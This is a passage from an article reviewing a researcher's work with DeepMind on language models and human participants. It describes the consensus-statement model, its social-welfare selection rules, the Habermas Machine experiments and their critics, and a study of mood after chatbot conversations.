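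Their 2025 paper is a new account of an older experiment. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) had already reported the same design, number of participants and main statistics. The later paper reprints the earlier figures with permission and has almost the same supplement. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence. They differ mainly in interpretation. The 2021 paper presented the agents as predicting how people would behave, while the 2025 paper puts the human findings first and treats the agents as one model that reproduces them.

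Kevin McKee managed the project and was joint first author of the 2021 paper. The 2025 paper does not list him as an author, although its contribution statement, unchanged from 2021, still credits him. According to the statement, Chadwick helped design the experiment with human participants and gave substantial help with the analysis and writing, while others built the agents and ran the experiments on them.

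## Language models trained and tested with human participants

In 2022 Chadwick co-wrote three DeepMind papers on training language models with human judgements. Two of them introduced systems that newer ones have since replaced. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* introduced GopherCite, which answered factual questions and supported its answers with quotations from its sources. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* introduced Sparrow, a chatbot whose developers wrote rules for it and asked people to judge whether its replies broke particular ones. DBLP, an online computer science bibliography, lists Chadwick as sixth of eleven authors on the GopherCite paper and ninth of 34 on the Sparrow paper.

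Chadwick had a much larger part in the year's other paper, on helping people agree. Most methods that train a model on people's ratings of its answers treat the raters as if they all wanted the same thing. Bakker and colleagues argued that this is reasonable for summarising an article, because raters can check a summary against the facts, but not for political questions on which well-informed people disagree. They therefore designed their model to write each consensus statement for a specific group.

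### The 2022 consensus model

According to the paper's contribution statement, Chadwick helped to conceive the project, design the experiments, build the app that participants used, and collect the data. He also helped to develop the method for choosing between statements, build the system that ran the model, analyse the results and write the paper. The statement doesn't list him among those who trained the models or compiled the questions. Asterisks seem to mark the people who led each task, and he has one for the experiments, the app, the data collection and the method for choosing between statements.

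The team wrote 152 questions, mostly about UK policy, and had Chinchilla generate more in the same style. After they removed those likely to draw extremist or discriminatory answers, 2,922 remained, including "Should we re-nationalise the railways?" They set aside 302 of these to test the model on topics absent from its training.

Altogether, 3,211 people in the UK took part, in 746 groups. Each person rated a one-line position on the question and then wrote a short paragraph giving their opinion. The language model received the question and the group's opinions and drafted 16 statements. A second model, called a reward model and trained on human ratings, then predicted how much each person would agree with each draft. Most reward models give a text one score for everybody, but this one took one person's opinion as part of its input, so it scored every draft separately for each member of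 the group.

The researchers trained the reward model on pairs of statements that the same person had rated, adjusting it until it could predict which of the two that person preferred. They ran the cycle of drafting, rating and training twice. They ignored agreement when they picked the examples for fine-tuning, because they wanted a choice of drafts that took different positions.

The choice itself depended on a social welfare function, a rule that combines the scores of several people into one score for the group. Bakker and colleagues used a family of such rules from economics:

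W = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ is the first person's predicted agreement, n is the number of people, and α sets how heavily the rule penalises inequality. When α is 0, W is the ordinary mean. When α is 1, the formula would require dividing by zero, so W is instead the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group. Economists call this last rule Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for arrangements that most benefit the worst off.

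The rule can matter a lot. Suppose a group has three members, and the reward model predicts scores of 6, 6 and 1 for one draft and 4, 4 and 4 for another.

| Predicted scores | Mean (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Minimum (α → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 1 | 4.33 | 3.30 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4 |

The mean picks the draft that two people love and one hates. The other two rules, and any rule with α above about 0.37, pick the draft that everybody finds tolerable. These results assume, as the researchers did for simplicity, that one person's score of 6 means the same as another's.

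### How well the statements worked

In the main tests, the team chose the draft statement with the highest mean predicted agreement. Participants preferred these statements to ones from versions of Chinchilla without fine-tuning more than 70% of the time. The advantage over the fine-tuned model without this selection step was much smaller, though still significant (p = 0.011), so most of the improvement came from fine-tuning.

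The team also showed people three of the model's statements alongside the opinions of the three other members of their group. People preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion 65% of the time, and about 60% of the time on topics absent from training. This is a fairly easy test for the model, because the people had argued for their own views rather than trying to write something the group could accept.

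In about half of the rounds, group members started on different sides of the question. In 40.8% of these rounds, the model produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with, without having spoken to any of them. But agreeing with a statement did not necessarily settle the question. In one example, a participant wanted lower speed limits to cut pollution and deaths, while two others thought the limits were mostly fine. The model's statement described the current limits as appropriate. It addressed the first participant's concerns by recommending stricter enforcement near schools and teaching drivers about fuel and pollution.

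To test whether the model used the group's opinions or just wrote pleasant statements that anybody would like, the researchers secretly left one or two people's opinions out of some drafts. Those people rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on the 7-point scale than people whose opinions were included, but rated quality about the same. The statements were therefore at least partly tailored to the group.

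In a separate experiment, the team compared the welfare functions that Chadwick had helped to build into the system. The choice of function made no reliable difference to either the average agreement or the agreement of the most reluctant member. The team points out that choosing by the mean had already raised the lowest ratings as well as the average. The 16 drafts may also have been so alike that different functions often picked the same one. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that a group can protect its minority by changing α.

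The eleven authors described three risks. Somebody could use a similar model to persuade people instead of helping them agree. The model's statements could contain factual errors, since the team had not trained it specifically for accuracy. And an organisation could present a consensus statement as unanimous when a minority had rejected it, or use it to justify something the group never wanted. They wrote that such systems needed considerable further work before anyone used them.

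### The Habermas Machine

Two years later, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) reported on a successor they had tested in experiments with 5,734 people. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Chadwick was fifth of twelve authors. The contribution statement credits him with helping to conceive and manage the project and develop its methods, but not with running the experiments or writing the paper.

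With the new system, participants, typically in groups of five, wrote their opinions, ranked several draft statements, and then wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group voted again. People preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. In a further experiment, they ranked revisions that used their criticisms above ones that ignored them, so they were not just preferring the latest version.

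The team also replaced the welfare function with a simulated election. The reward model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice voting rule picked the winner. This removes the need to compare how strongly different people feel, but it does not necessarily help minorities. In the invented example above, two people out of three would rank the 6, 6, 1 draft first, so it would win.

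To see how minorities fared, the researchers used software that converts text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the criticisms seem to have moved the text towards their views. People's own views still tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

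To compare the machine with human mediators, the team recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received some training and a bonus for every statement that their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer (about 126 words against 105), but people endorsed them more strongly even after the team adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority. The mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine could beat a professional.

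Groups were less divided afterwards, with the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question widening by about eight points on average. The gap did not change when people only read and rated one another's opinions, so exposure to other views doesn't explain the result. But a human mediator may do just as well. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the human's statement had won. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the paper's supplement, also describes the two as about equal at producing convergence. The machine has a clearer advantage in speed, since it wrote statements in seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes.

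Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population took part in an online citizens' assembly over three weeks in 2023. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. These shifts could mean that people had reasoned their way to similar conclusions, or that the machine's statements had influenced them. The team checked whether groups moved further when the statements leaned more towards one side, and found no significant link (p = 0.15), though this doesn't rule out a small bias.

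### Critics of the machine

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, accepts the statistics but denies that the participants were deliberating. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, he objects that they wrote alone and never interacted with one another. He thinks people come to understand and respect their opponents through the friction of arguing with them, and that the machine removes this friction. The study measured agreement but not trust, empathy or respect, so it can't show whether people understood each other better or had simply found wording they could all accept.

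Some of the machine's developers, though not Chadwick, responded to this criticism in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They concede that people may not build trust and empathy when they never meet. But they argue that this matters more for resolving a conflict than for agreeing on a document, and that an online system could include many people who would never get to take part in person. They also cite surveys in which participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure. But those surveys asked about the process and the issue and don't show whether participants came to respect one another, so Sætra's main point stands.

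Other critics question the goal of agreement. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers built the system to produce agreement and then counted agreement as success. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design reduces people to producing and rating opinions. Habermas may not support the design either, since *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never made consensus the purpose of deliberation. The 2024 paper partly anticipates this objection, saying that a group statement can describe a range of views and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. However, the survey asked people whether they personally agreed with the statement, which is different from endorsing it because the process was fair.

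Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a more practical concern in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. They argue that people may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood how it worked and thought it more objective than it was, according to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by the philosophy research group MINT. Their explanation is plausible because participants knew that an algorithm had produced the group statements. A test in which people don't know who wrote each statement would help show whether it is right.

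No independent replication has turned up, although the team has released its questions and participants' ratings for others to analyse. *Habermolt* (2026) treats the machine as an established advance but points out that it saves work only for the mediator. Participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, so the paper proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. In a 2026 essay, the developers leave open whether people would take part honestly if a real political decision depended on the result.

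### Happiness after talking to a chatbot

Chadwick's most recent known study of language models was about their effect on mood. Heffner and colleagues had 334 Americans talk to a chatbot based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 193 others write journal entries on the same topics, which ranged from gratitude to depression. After each conversation or entry, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Ratings were higher after the conversations. The difference was significant for nine of the twelve shared topics and largest for unhappy ones.

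The chatbot and journal groups spent a similar total time on their activities but divided it differently. People in the chatbot group had three conversations of about five minutes each, while the journal writers spent about a minute on each topic. Someone who had just brought up a painful memory therefore had about five minutes to recover before rating their mood in the chatbot group, but about one minute in the journal group. The journal entries averaged 12 words, far fewer than people would normally write in a journal to feel better.

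The researchers assigned topics at random, but they describe collecting the chatbot users and journal writers as separate samples and do not report assigning people to the two groups at random. The chatbot users were 45 years old on average and 43% were women, while the journal writers were 37 on average and 62% were women. The result held after the team controlled for age, gender, education and symptoms of depression, and people's first messages to the chatbot were similar in length and tone to the journal entries. These checks help but cannot replace random assignment. The team also excluded 48 of the original 382 chatbot users, some because they had not finished all three conversations. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to stop, excluding them would have made it look better.

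To explain the effect, Heffner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the emotional tone of each message from 0 to 10. They then modelled happiness as a weighted sum of "sentiment prediction errors", the differences between the tone of a person's messages and the tone they expected:

happiness ~ β₁ × error₁ + β₂ × error₂ + … + βₙ × errorₙ

The expected tone for the first message was neutral, or 5. For later messages, it was the tone of the person's first message. Someone who began at 3 and ended at 6 would have a first error of −2 and a last error of +3. Both the first and last errors predicted happiness, and the model also predicted the journal writers' average happiness fairly well (r = 0.47). But nobody asked participants what they expected. The later "errors" measure how much more positive people's messages became, so the model only indirectly supports the idea that expectations explain the effect.

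The chatbot was usually more positive than the person, and on unhappy topics people's messages gradually became more positive too. Heffner and colleagues warn that steering people towards cheerful subjects could distract them from deeper therapeutic work. They did not follow up with participants after the session, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted. At the end of 2025, the database of computer science authors still listed the study only as a preprint, and no journal version has been found.
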